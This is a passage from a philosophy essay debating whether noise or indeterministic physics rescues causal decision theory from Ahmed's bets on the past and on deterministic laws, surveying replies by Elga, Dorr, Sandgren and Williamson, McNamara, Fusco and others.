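| Ahmed's stochastic bet | $4 | $2 | above 75% |
| Newcomb's problem with a personality test | $1,000 | $50 | above 52.5% |
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | above 50.05% |

These thresholds assume that the match is equally reliable for both actions, which a low rate of noise doesn't guarantee. Suppose that Suzie has a 99% chance of lowering her hand if Q is true and a 99% chance of raising it if Q is false. If her credence in Q is 0.5 before she acts, then r is 0.99 for both actions, and the theories recommend different actions at the original stakes. But if her credence in Q is already 0.99, she is as likely to raise her hand with Q true (0.99 × 0.01) as with Q false (0.01 × 0.99), so her credence in Q given that she raises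 it is 0.5. EDT then values raising at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50 and lowering at about $1, and so agrees with CDT.

So 1% noise can end the conflict for an agent that is already nearly sure what the past was like, whereas an agent that starts out undecided would need more than 9%. This is the best case here for the argument from noise, but noise doesn't remove the problem in general, because Billy can choose who gets the offer.

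### Probable losses and Newcomb's problem

A causal decision theorist can accept this arithmetic but deny that it counts against CDT. Raising the hand is a certain loss under determinism but only a probable loss once there is some noise, and causal decision theorists already accept probable losses of this kind in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose a thousand people raise their hands in the original bet with r = 0.99. About 990 lose $1 and about ten win $10, so together they lose about $890. But each of the 990 would have lost $10 by lowering their hand. The laws and the past leave that alternative open, so a causal decision theorist can appeal to it without imagining that the laws are broken. The people who lowered their hands did better because the past was favourable to them, just as most one-boxers did better because the predictor had put a million dollars in their box.

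Elga holds that Suzie's bet is already closely parallel to Newcomb's problem under determinism. Suzie is certain that she can't influence the past, and she does better by raising her hand whatever the past was like. The same two facts support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who finds them convincing there has reason to accept CDT's advice to Suzie. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) defends CDT against Elga's proof partly by treating the laws of nature as predictors.

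Ahmed gives two reasons for thinking that Suzie's case is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem. First, many thoughtful people would take both boxes even from an infallible predictor, but everyone to whom Ahmed presented the deterministic bet, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower their hand. Second, Newcomb's predictor is far-fetched, so a causal decision theorist can disregard CDT's bad advice about it, whereas sensible people do believe in determinism.

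The second reason still applies when the laws are stochastic. The first is much weaker, because Ahmed informally polled people about a certain loss, not about a bet that loses 80% or 99% of the time. Even in the deterministic case, not everyone shares the intuition. To Schwarz, the past state looks like a prediction that the agent will lower its hand. That prediction would be good news, but the agent controls only whether it performs the pleasant act of raising its hand, so raising seems better. Schwarz isn't firm about this view, and is inclined to think that there is no fact about what the agent should do, because the supposition that CDT requires may be undefined. That answer looks harder to give when the laws are stochastic, because raising the hand is then compatible with both the laws and the past.

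Other philosophers agree with Ahmed about the deterministic bet but not about Newcomb's problem. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, compares raising the hand to betting that you are not taking that same bet. He recommends EDT assuming the past determines the action, and CDT assuming it doesn't. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose that an agent should first ignore any outcome that would certainly violate the laws, then apply CDT to the rest. In Suzie's deterministic bet, this removes the $10 prize and the $10 loss, so she should lower her hand. In Newcomb's problem it removes nothing, so she should take both boxes.

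A theory like this has to say what happens when the agent is slightly less than certain. Sandgren and Williamson consider an agent who is 99% confident that P determines lowering and 99% confident that its falsity determines raising. They describe three options:

- The agent ignores only outcomes that it is certain would violate the laws. No outcome qualifies here, so it should raise its hand.
- The agent ignores outcomes that it is confident enough would violate the laws. With a threshold slightly below 99%, it should lower its hand. The difficulty is to explain why a fall in confidence from 99% to 98.99% should matter so much, and Sandgren and Williamson suggest that the threshold may be vague.
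- The agent ignores outcomes that it knows would violate the laws. What it should do then depends on how it came by its beliefs, among other things.

Sandgren and Williamson don't choose between these. They also set aside the case where the laws themselves give the action a 99% chance, although physical indeterminism would produce this kind of case. McNamara, who revises CDT's counterfactuals to deal with Ahmed's bets, likewise assumes determinism and leaves indeterministic laws for later work.

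The first option makes the agent's choice depend on whether its credence is exactly 1 or very slightly lower. Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1984 to theories that treat Newcomb's problem this way, arguing that such a small change can't affect what someone ought to do. Sandgren and Williamson reply that it might, because it can be the difference between an impossible outcome and a possible one.

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), Ahmed argues that it is irrational to care whether a predictor is certainly correct, and that people who do care are subject to a well-documented cognitive illusion. As Sandgren and Williamson explain it, a predictor with 99% reliability is like a lottery with a 99% chance of a predictor who is certainly right and a 1% chance of one who is certainly wrong. Somebody who would take one box when the predictor is certainly right should also take one box in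 the lottery, where one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing only $11,000. Sandgren and Williamson answer that CDT can't divide the possibilities this way. Once the contents of the box are fixed, the agent makes the prediction right or wrong by choosing, so whether the predictor is right depends on the choice.

Ahmed's claim that infallibility makes no difference doesn't by itself tell us which theory to accept. Someone could consistently lower their hand and take one box at every level of reliability, or raise their hand and take both boxes at every level. But if Ahmed is right, adding a little noise can't help defend CDT's advice. The advice is either absurd both when r is 1 and when r is 0.999999, or acceptable in both cases, and then causal decision theorists don't need the noise. Noise helps only people who think certainty is special, like Kment and perhaps Sandgren and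 Williamson, and it leaves them with an ordinary Newcomb problem, about which evidential and causal decision theorists still disagree.

### Bets on entangled particles

Ahmed also looked for a conflict in quantum mechanics. *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (Ahmed and Caulton, 2014) uses an experiment on entangled particles, pairs whose measurement results stay correlated even when the particles are far apart. "EPR" stands for Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, who first drew attention to such pairs. The experiment doesn't depend on a predictor or on the past fixing anyone's action.

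A source sends one particle of each pair to receiver A and the other to receiver B. Each receiver has a switch with three settings and displays "yes" or "no" when its particle arrives. Experimenters observe three regularities:

- When the switches are on the same setting, the readings always match.
- When the switches are on different settings, the readings match 25% of the time.
- Each receiver on its own displays "yes" half the time, at random.

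A natural explanation for why the readings always match on the same setting is that both particles leave the source with the same list of answers, such as "yes" for setting 1, "yes" for setting 2 and "no" for setting 3. But since each answer is "yes" or "no", at least two of the three must be the same. So for every list, the readings match on at least one of the three pairs of different settings (1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3). If the lists had nothing to do with the choice of settings, the readings on different settings would match at least a third of the time on average, not a quarter. This is a simple version of a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964. The limit of one third is a Bell inequality, and experiments have repeatedly violated such limits.

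In *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, Schwarz describes a bet that exploits the difference between a third and a quarter. The bettor chooses one of the three pairs of different settings, then bets either that the readings will match, which pays $2, or that they will differ, which pays $1. According to quantum mechanics, a bet on matching is worth 0.25 × 2 = $0.50 and a bet on differing is worth 0.75 × 1 = $0.75. EDT therefore recommends betting that they will differ.

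Ahmed and Caulton argue that CDT may recommend the opposite. Let c₁₂ be the bettor's credence that the readings would match if the switches were on 1 and 2, and define c₁₃ and c₂₃ likewise. If CDT has to treat the answers as fixed independently of the settings, then by Bell's reasoning these three credences add up to at least 1, so the best bet on matching is worth at least as much as the best bet on differing. If, say, c₁₂ is 0.5 and the other two are 0.25, a bet on matching with settings 1 and 2 seems to be worth $1 and the best bet on differing $0.75. But the first bet earns an average of only 50 cents in the long run.

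Whether CDT does have to reason like this depends on what explains the correlations. Ahmed and Caulton consider eight hypotheses and find a conflict on three of them, all of which include a correlation with no causal explanation:

- The particles do carry lists of answers, and the lists correlate with the settings that the experimenter will choose, although neither causes the other.
- The two readings correlate with each other, but no causal link or common cause connects them.
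- The reading on one receiver correlates with the setting of the other, again without a causal link.

On the second and third hypotheses the particles carry no lists, so Ahmed and Caulton need a further argument. They say that CDT is about how strongly one event tends to bring about another, so it should treat causally unconnected readings as independent. Suppose both switches are on the same setting, and let a and b be the chances of "yes" at the two receivers. If the readings are independent, the chance that they match is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Since they always match, this must equal 1, so a and b are either both 0 or both 1. Each setting then has a definite answer, just as it would if the particles carried lists.

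A simpler bet uses two switches that are both on setting 3. It pays $1 if the readings match, and the bettor buys it for less than $1, say 90 cents. EDT recommends buying at any such price, because the readings always match. CDT recommends refusing at some of these prices if it gives a match any credence below 1. Ahmed and Caulton conclude that anyone who gives even a little credence to one of the three hypotheses has a strong reason to reject CDT. They concede that the many-worlds theory doesn't produce the conflict.

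Koberinski and colleagues reply that these are not Newcomb problems. The choice of bet neither causes the readings nor provides evidence about them, so EDT and CDT should use the same probabilities. They deny that CDT depends on any special notion of causation. A causal decision theorist needs the chance of each outcome given each action, and overwhelming experimental evidence shows that quantum mechanics gives those chances correctly. A causal decision theorist should take a lawlike correlation into account even if it has no cause.

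They also argue that Ahmed and Caulton's assumptions contradict the second and third hypotheses. The second is that the readings are not independent of each other, and the third is that a reading is not independent of the distant setting, yet Ahmed and Caulton require CDT to assume independence in both cases. Together these requirements imply a Bell inequality, which experiments have refuted. An evidential decision theorist who accepted them would also bet against the evidence.

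Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this in a footnote to *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, where they say that CDT uses single-case chances, which can vary between runs and so needn't equal long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's theorem already allows for such variation. If the chances in every run satisfy the inequality, so does their average, and long-run frequencies will be close to that average as long as the settings don't depend on what varies.

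Schwarz independently reaches the same conclusion and doubts that any coherent kind of chance measures causal influence. Suppose the experiment has finished with both switches on 3, and someone who hasn't seen the result is offered the bet on matching readings. Buying the bet has no influence on the readings. If this lack of influence made the chance of a match only one half, the chance would still be one half after the matching readings had appeared.

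This reply seems convincing for the second and third hypotheses but is weaker for the first. On the first, Koberinski and colleagues object that another theorem, by Bell, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker, shows that the kind of list Ahmed and Caulton use cannot account for quantum mechanics in general. But lists can reproduce the statistics for this device's three settings as long as they correlate with the settings. For example, when the switches are going to be on 1 and 2, the answers for 1 and 2 need to agree only a quarter of the time.

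Physicists call the assumption that there is no such correlation "no conspiracy". A bettor who rejects it is in much the same position as Suzie, because the bettor's choice of settings is evidence about a past state of the particles that the choice cannot affect. CDT therefore uses the same credences about the lists for every choice, and can recommend a bet that pays less on average.

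## Bets on deterministic laws of nature

Ahmed's other case against CDT is a bet on the laws of nature. A scientist is finishing a paper about L, a system of deterministic laws. Her experiments support L, and her credence in it is just below 1. She has only the conclusion left to write, in which she will either endorse L or deny it, and she cares only about getting this right. She has no idea whether L determines that she will endorse it or deny it.

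It seems obvious that the scientist should endorse L. But on the standard theory of counterfactuals, CDT permits her to deny L, and requires her to deny it unless she is certain that L is true. Schwarz doubts that the bet on the past counts against CDT but agrees with Ahmed about this bet, and *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* treats it as the real challenge.

### Small miracles

Suppose L is true and the scientist endorses it. L and the past together entail that she does, so to imagine her denying L, we have to change either the past or the laws. David Lewis changed the laws. On his account, history would have been exactly the same until shortly before she wrote. Then a "small miracle", a localised exception to the actual laws, would have occurred, probably in her head, and events would have followed lawfully from there to her denial. This event violates our laws, but the imagined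 world has slightly different laws that allow it. Since L allows no exceptions, L is false in that world.

Causal decision theorists usually adopt this account, which works well for Newcomb's problem. For a bet on L, the results are strange:

| Actual situation | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | she would win | she would win, because a miracle would have made L false |
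| L is true and she denies it | she would lose, because a miracle would have made L false | she would lose |
| L is false | she would lose | she would win |

The last row assumes that if L is false, it would still have been false had she acted differently. Denying L is then never worse than endorsing it, and it is better if L is false. If a win is worth 1, the expected value of denying L in CDT minus that of endorsing it equals her credence that L is false, so the options would tie if she were certain of L. With a credence of 0.99 in L, and an independent credence of 0.9 that she will endorse it, endorsing is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and denying is worth 0.891 + 0.01 = 0.901.

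Schwarz derives the same advice without mentioning miracles. Either the distant past and L together entail that she endorses L, or they don't, and she can't affect which. If they do, denying L is sure to win, because she could deny L only if L were false, whereas endorsing L is merely likely to win. If they don't, endorsing L is sure to lose, and denying L has at least a small chance of winning. So denying L is better whatever the past was like.

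### When the laws leave both choices open

Both derivations require that L and the past entail what the scientist does. Suppose instead that L is a theory with chances, such as a collapse theory, and that a quantum event in her brain just before she wrote gave her some chance of writing each conclusion. If she endorses L, history could have gone differently from that moment without breaking any law. So if she had denied L, L would still have been true and she would have lost. She therefore wins by endorsing L if it is true and by denying it if it is false, so according to CDT she should follow her credences.

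The argument from noise succeeds most clearly against bets on deterministic laws. In bets on the past, CDT's advice is the same whether the past settles the action or only makes it likely. In bets on the laws, even a very small chance removes the bad advice altogether, because an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance doesn't break a law when it happens.

But only objective chance helps, and only if the chance event occurs shortly before the action. Lewis's account holds history fixed until about then, so if everything since an earlier chance event has followed deterministically from it, a different action would still need a miracle.

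### A bet for someone who doubts determinism

The success is also limited to bets on indeterministic laws. CDT uses the agent's credences, so even an agent whose actions are thoroughly chancy can face the problem if it gives some credence to a deterministic theory.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 in a deterministic theory L and a credence of 0.1 that it will bet on L, and regards the two as independent. A winning bet on L pays $10 and a winning bet against L pays $1. Losing costs nothing. On the miracle account, the possibilities are:

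| Situation | Credence | A bet on L would pay | A bet against L would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true, agent bets on L | 0.03 | $10 | $1 |
| L is true, agent bets against L | 0.27 | $0 | $0 |
| L is false, agent bets on L | 0.07 | $0 | $1 |
| L is false, agent bets against L | 0.63 | $0 | $1 |

Under CDT, the bet on L is worth $0.30 (0.03 × $10) and the bet against L is worth $0.73 ($0.03 + $0.07 + $0.63), so the agent should bet against L. But the ordinary expected winnings are $3.00 (0.3 × $10) for the bet on L and $0.70 (0.7 × $1) for the bet against it. EDT gives these same values because the choice of bet is no evidence about L. Following CDT therefore costs the agent $2.30 on average. The calculation does not depend on whether L is true.

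A lower credence in L doesn't remove the problem. Let p be the credence in L, b the credence that the agent will bet on L, and x the prize in dollars for a winning bet on L, with the other prize still $1. The ordinary calculation favours betting on L when px is greater than 1 − p. CDT favours betting against L when pbx is less than 1 − p + pb. Both are true when

(1 − p)/p < x < 1 + (1 − p)/(pb)

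Since b is at most 1, the upper limit is at least $1 above the lower one, so such a bet exists for every non-zero credence in L. If b is 0.1, the prize can be anywhere between $19 and $191 for a credence of 0.05 in L, and between about $1 million and $10 million for a credence of one in a million.

An agent could escape every such bet only by having a credence of exactly zero in every deterministic theory. Physicists still defend deterministic readings of quantum theory, so it is hard to see what evidence could justify that. This defence of CDT therefore requires a probability of exactly 0, even though the argument from noise was meant to show that the puzzles depend on probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. In CDT's favour, few people will ever be offered millions of dollars for betting correctly on a theory they consider almost certainly false.

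CDT's recommendation also depends on what the agent expects to do. In the example with a $10 prize, CDT would recommend betting on L if the agent's credence that it will bet on L were above about 26%. If the agent expects to bet against L, CDT recommends betting against L.

### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Several philosophers have tried to repair CDT without relying on physical indeterminism. Most trace the problem to the small miracles. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ instead. On this view, if you had blinked a moment ago, history would have been slightly different all the way back.

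Lewis doubted that this could work, because small differences in our world soon grow into large ones. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous, so if we start from a state close enough to the real one, we can find a lawful history that stays as close to the real one as we like for any finite time. Atoms would have been arranged slightly differently, but everyday events, such as what you ate for breakfast, would have been the same.

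McNamara retells another example of Dorr's, which makes the miracle account look bad even outside decision theory. Frank has spent his career defending L, which is true. In a public debate, Nancy argues against him that L has exceptions. On the miracle account, if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake.

If the laws would have been the same had the agent acted differently, a bet on L wins whenever L is true, and CDT values the two bets in the earlier example at $3.00 and $0.70. But letting the past vary instead creates a new problem, which *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* illustrates with another scientist. She is certain of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in an exact state H, and she has to endorse or deny H. On Dorr's account, if she had chosen differently, the past would have been different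 and H might have been false. CDT therefore permits her to deny H, just as it permitted the first scientist to deny L.

Dorr thinks it matters less if the exact arrangement of atoms long ago varies than if the laws do, because people spend their lives trying to discover the laws but rarely care about that arrangement. This seems reasonable as a point about how we talk, but Williamson and Sandgren answer that it doesn't justify betting against something one is almost sure of.

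Schwarz prefers Dorr's version of CDT to EDT but has a different worry. Dorr's theory recommends some actions because the past would have been better if the agent took them, even though taking them doesn't make the past better. Schwarz asks why that should count in favour of an action.

### Impossible worlds and selective CDT

Williamson and Sandgren want to keep both the past and the laws, so they allow the imagined world to be impossible. If the first scientist had denied L, they suggest, the past would have been the same and L would still have been true, even though together they entail that she endorses L. She would therefore have lost the bet. Such a world contains a contradiction, so they require it to be as much like a possible world as it can be, apart from the one impossibility that allows the different action. Otherwise the nearest world in which she denies L might be one where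 she also endorses it.

The proposal also answers Ahmed's argument that any theory worth calling causal must permit the agent to deny L. That argument compares only possible worlds. No possible world where she denies L and loses has the same past and laws as one where she endorses L and wins, but there is such a pair once impossible worlds are included.

The main objection is that the proposal abandons a very plausible rule of reasoning, which says that if two things would have been true, then whatever they jointly entail would have been true too. Dorr holds that abandoning this rule is worse than accepting that either the past or the laws would have been different, at least when the imagined action is possible. Schwarz once made a similar proposal but was uneasy about it, because it is unclear what value an agent should give to a contradictory outcome. Williamson and Sandgren value each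 impossible world by the prize the agent gets there.

Impossible worlds are controversial even for their more usual purpose of making sense of conditionals about impossibilities, such as claims about what would have happened if Hobbes had squared the circle. In *Counterpossibles*, Timothy Williamson (the Oxford philosopher, not Sandgren's co-author) defends the orthodox view that all such conditionals are true, and attributes the impression that some are false to a fallible mental shortcut. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers another theory on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. Schwarz is unconvinced, and explains why in the post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*.

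*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers an alternative for readers who dislike impossible worlds. When scientists argue about L, they are arguing about whether this world obeys L. If the bet is on that claim, it doesn't matter what would have been true in a world with a miracle, and denying L would still have been a mistake. Ahmed could insist that the bet is instead on whether L holds in whichever world the scientist would have been in. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this isn't a genuine decision, because her choice would alter how her options are connected to the prizes.

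Both proposals have an awkward side effect. Suppose a friend tells the scientist that if L is true, it determines that she won't endorse L. Endorsing L is now certain to lose, but CDT with the laws held fixed still recommends it, because her credence in L hasn't changed. Sandgren and Williamson's selective CDT avoids this by excluding outcomes that the agent knows would break the laws. The only outcome left for endorsing L is the one where L is false, so endorsing is worth 0. Denying L is worth her credence that L is false, which is small but positive.

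Selective CDT also allows for agents who are unsure whether determinism is true. Sandgren and Williamson give an example with three hypotheses:

| | P: the agent is bound to take A₂ | Q: the agent is bound to take A₁ | R: nothing settles the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A₁ | $10 | $1 | $10 |
| Take A₂ | $2 | −$10 | −$10 |

Ordinary CDT always recommends A₁. Selective CDT ignores A₁ under P and A₂ under Q, then rescales the remaining credences. If P and Q are equally likely, it recommends A₂ when the credence in R is below about 2.4% and A₁ when the credence is higher. So the agent's confidence in indeterminism can change selective CDT's advice without reaching certainty.

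The main doubt about selective CDT is whether it always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as many people want a causal theory to do. Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, thinks that it handles Ahmed's cases well but raises several worries on this point. For example, it might not recommend both boxes if the agent knows that the predictor deduced its choice from the laws and an earlier state of the world. A wrong prediction would then break the laws, so selective CDT would ignore the two outcomes in which the predictor is wrong. That leaves $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so the theory would recommend taking one.

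### Counterfactuals that depend on the question

McNamara thinks Lewis and Dorr both look for a single rule where there isn't one. If Caesar had fought in Korea, would he have used nuclear weapons or catapults? Either answer can be right, depending on whether we are discussing modern weapons or Caesar's own. On McNamara's theory, the context raises a question, and we keep its answer fixed when we imagine a different action. The answers must be outside the agent's causal influence and compatible with each of its options.

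In the bet on L, the question kept fixed is whether L is true. If L is true, it is also true in the nearest world where the scientist denies it, so under CDT the value of endorsing L equals her credence in L. In Newcomb's problem, the question kept fixed is how much money is in the opaque box, and the agent should take both boxes. The bet on the past raises two questions that can't both be kept fixed, one about the past alone and one about the past and the laws. McNamara proposes fixing neither, and the theory then gives the same advice as EDT.

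The obvious objection is that the result depends largely on which question is chosen. If the question in Newcomb's problem were whether the predictor is right, keeping the answer fixed would favour taking one box. McNamara replies that the agent can influence whether the prediction is right, so that question doesn't qualify. This is convincing for Newcomb's problem, but it is less clear why two competing questions should cancel out. McNamara has some sympathy for the view that the bet on the past has no single right answer, and rejects it mainly because one option seems clearly irrational, so somebody who doesn't share that intuition has little reason to accept the rule.

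Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, likewise argue that the debate over miracles ignores how much counterfactuals depend on context. They also discuss decision theories that use counterfactuals. If they are right, noise can't settle the matter, because a context could make it appropriate to hold L fixed even when L is deterministic.

### Elga's dilemma

Each of these repairs gives something up, and Elga proves that this is unavoidable. Elga's agent has a credence above one half in L and can either raise its hand or not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that the agent raises its hand. Elga asks for two verdicts:

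- If raising its hand counts as endorsing L, and not raising it as denying L, an agent that cares only about the truth should raise its hand.
- If the agent instead gets a large prize when H is true, and a small bonus for not raising its hand, it should not raise its hand. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million dollars.

The proof covers every theory that, like EDT and CDT, works by supposition. The first verdict requires L to be more probable supposing the hand goes up than not-L is supposing it stays down. The second requires H to be no more probable supposing the hand goes up than supposing it stays down, since otherwise a large enough prize would outweigh the bonus.

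But if the hand goes up and L is true, H is true as well, and if the hand stays down and H is true, L is false. Writing "up" and "down" for the two suppositions, we get:

Pr(not-L, down) < Pr(L, up) ≤ Pr(H, up) ≤ Pr(H, down) ≤ Pr(not-L, down)

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so that number would have to be smaller than itself.

Dorr rejects the second verdict, holding that the past would have been different. Selective CDT and McNamara's theory also reject it, at least in some cases, as does Kment's hybrid rule. Accepting both verdicts by using impossible worlds requires leaving Elga's general scheme, which assumes that the supposed worlds are possible. Elga notes that a philosopher could also reject the first verdict. If laws are just summaries of what happens, someone might argue that an agent's action helps to cause them.

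Elga also shows why a credence above one half matters. A causal decision theorist might want the agent's credences in L and H to stay the same whichever action the agent supposes. But L implies H on the supposition that the hand goes up, and not-H on the supposition that it stays down, so the credence in L can't exceed the credence in either H or not-H. Since those two credences sum to one, the credence in L can be at most one half. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in L and 0.5 in H could keep both fixed.

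Someone who thinks the laws are probably chancy may therefore escape Elga's dilemma. But they still need a theory of counterfactuals, and if they choose the miracle account, they get the bad advice about the $10 bet.

Fusco accepts Elga's mathematics but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof assumes that the agent has the same credences in both problems. In Fusco's view, an agent's credences can start out the same in both and then change as the agent responds to the prizes.

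Fusco illustrates this with a woman who lives in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go. Suppose her initial credence that she will go is 0.25. Under CDT, the expected value of staying is 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and the expected value of going is 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As she settles on staying, she becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, so staying looks even better.

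In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it predicted that she would stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus either way. This is a Newcomb problem, and according to CDT she should go. As she goes, she becomes less confident that she has the $20. She starts with the same credences in both problems but acts on different ones.

Fusco also treats L as a predictor of what the agent will do. The agent becomes more confident of H as it prepares to endorse L, and less confident of H as it prepares to take the bonus. If it faces both of Elga's problems at once, the combined prizes create a new problem that need not have the structure of Newcomb's problem. If the agent is offered $2,000 for being right about L and a $1,000 bonus for keeping its hand down, it can reasonably give up the bonus.

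This answers Elga's proof as stated, but it doesn't explain why CDT should recommend endorsing L. Suppose the agent keeps its credence in H fixed, because H is about the past. If it raises its hand, L can be true only if H is, so the probability that endorsing L wins is at most its credence in H. If it keeps its hand down, H guarantees that L is false, so the probability that denying L wins is at least its credence in H. Endorsing L is therefore never more likely to win than denying it, whatever the agent's credences have become by the time it acts. To get the verdict nearly everyone wants, Fusco would have to let the agent's credence in H vary with the supposed action, but Fusco takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different.

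## Whether believing you are determined changes what you should do

Premise 3 of the argument from noise is that decision theory doesn't have to work for agents that cannot exist. The comparison with engineers, who don't design bridges for a world without gravity, gives the premise only weak support. Some philosophers offer a better reason. They hold that if the past and the laws fix what an agent does, the agent isn't making a decision, so a decision theory can't give it bad advice.

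### The view that there is no decision to make

In 1988, Jordan Howard Sobel considered predictors that cannot be wrong. As Sandgren and Williamson explain, he argued that an agent that regards itself as free must treat a false prediction as at least possible. An agent that is certain the predictor is right can't do that. It has to think that only one of its actions is open, although it can't tell which until it decides.

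Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea behind CDT. Imagine that Fred knows everything causally upstream of your choice between A and B. On Pruss's account, when you decide, you are trying to estimate two unknown values, one for each option given what Fred knows. But if determinism is true, Fred can work out which option you will take, so it makes no sense to ask whether the other would be better news to him, and its value is undefined. Pruss concludes that an agent who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate.

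The difficulty also affects agents who merely suspect that determinism is true, and Solomon treats the possibility of predetermined choices as a challenge for CDT in general. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.01 in a state S, in which the opaque box is empty and the past and the laws make the agent take both boxes. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent needs a utility for one-boxing in S, but one-boxing contradicts S, so the combination has no sensible utility. EDT would give the combination a probability of zero. CDT can't easily do so, because the agent's choice has no influence on S, and the case for two-boxing depends on holding the credences in such states fixed. The expected utility of one-boxing therefore includes 0.01 times an undefined quantity, which makes the whole sum undefined. A credence of one in a billion would have the same effect.

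A causal decision theorist can avoid this in several ways, but each has a drawback. The agent could always assume that nothing has settled its present choice, whatever its evidence. It could give the contradictory combinations a weight of zero, but then the weights depend on the action, and the agent may take one box. Or it could value the contradictory combinations at whatever the payoff table lists, but then following CDT leads it to choose badly in Ahmed's bets.

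The argument from noise is a version of the first way out that uses physics to justify the assumption. But physics would have to justify giving exactly zero credence to the claim that the past and the laws fix this particular choice, so undetermined events at other times and places don't help.

The causal decision theorist James Joyce gives the most careful version of the "no decision" view in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. He says that an agent facing a deterministic bet has no alternative to what she does, and so no better alternative. Unlike Sobel, Joyce doesn't think that determinism itself abolishes choice. As Sandgren and Williamson explain, he thinks that whether an agent has a choice depends on how she divides up the possibilities. An agent wondering whether to carry an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", each of which is compatible with either action. She could also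 use the state "rain, and the laws determine that I take the umbrella", but then she would be predicting her action, not choosing it. In the bet on the past, the payoffs depend on what the past determines, so the agent must use states of this second sort.

Elga adds that Joyce's claim is strictly about which cases are genuine Newcomb problems. The argument for two-boxing is that one option is better whatever the state of the world, and Joyce needs to deny that this argument applies to a bet on the past. McNamara reports that Joyce similarly clarified in conversation that an agent can be certain of determinism and still see itself as free, except in some unusual problems.

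Evidential decision theorists have used this kind of reply too. According to Joyce's *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, came to argue that Newcomb problems are not decisions. A causal decision theorist who wants to exclude Ahmed's bets therefore needs a principle that doesn't also exclude Newcomb's problem, which is the main reason for accepting CDT.

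### What a deliberating agent has to believe

The "no decision" view assumes that a person can't deliberate about an action while believing that the past may have ruled it out. Philosophers of action have debated this assumption separately from decision theory.

Peter van Inwagen holds that deliberating between two actions shows that a person believes they can perform either. His example is a person in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which. This person can wonder which door will open, but it is hard to imagine them deliberating about which door to leave by. Van Inwagen also thinks that nobody can do otherwise in a deterministic world. So a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs, because they believe both that they can perform either action and that they can perform only one.

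Tomis Kapitan replies that deliberation requires only that the options be open *relative to what the agent believes*, meaning that the agent's beliefs don't settle which one it will take. A determinist can easily satisfy this condition, because hardly anyone knows enough about the past and the laws to deduce their own next action. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, describes the appeal of accounts like this, which use only ordinary beliefs to explain why we seem free. If we are free, they explain what that freedom consists in, and if we aren't, they explain why we mistakenly think we are.

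But uncertainty can't be all that deliberation requires, because the person in the room is also uncertain which door they will leave by. Dana Nelkin argues that deliberators must also see their own deliberation as what explains which action they take. Derk Pereboom, who thinks that determinism would rule out moral responsibility but not deliberation, combines two conditions:

- The agent isn't certain which of the actions it will take, and doesn't believe of any particular one that settled facts exclude it.
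- The agent believes that, under normal conditions, it would perform whichever action it judged best after deliberating.

The person in the room doesn't meet Pereboom's second condition, because they might judge it best to leave by the left door, push it, and find that it doesn't open. Ahmed's bettor meets both conditions. She doesn't know what the past determines, and if she decides to lower her hand, it will go down. The past fixes her action by fixing her deliberation and its result, so it won't stop her from acting on her decision.

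This seems to answer van Inwagen's example, although someone who shares his view of freedom can still say that the determinist is making a mistake. But the determinist still chooses, and can choose well or badly. If Pereboom's conditions are roughly right, an agent's certainty about what it will do is what prevents it from deliberating. This is a separate puzzle, and it can arise without determinism.

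### Advice for people who believe in determinism

Premise 3 is about agents that cannot exist, but decision theory works from an agent's credences. Even if physicists prove tomorrow that the laws are indeterministic, some people will still have had to make decisions while reasonably confident that the laws were deterministic.

Ahmed holds that a decision theory must advise people who believe they are determined. His argument assumes very little about freedom, and he doesn't have to say what freedom consists in. If a person is free to do either of two things, there is some point in deliberating about which to do. And if there is some point in deliberating, a decision theory should be able to help.

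Sandgren and Williamson find it odd that the payoffs should affect whether someone faces a decision. A determinist deciding whether to take an umbrella can't excuse a bad choice by saying that it was already determined and they merely found out what it was. It is hard to see why that excuse should become a good one when money depends on what the past determined.

They also describe two people, Barbara and Ian, who face the same bet with different beliefs:

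| | P: the past fixes A₂ | Q: the past fixes A₁ | R: the past fixes A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A₁ | $0 | −$100 | $200 |
| Take A₂ | $100 | $0 | $0 |

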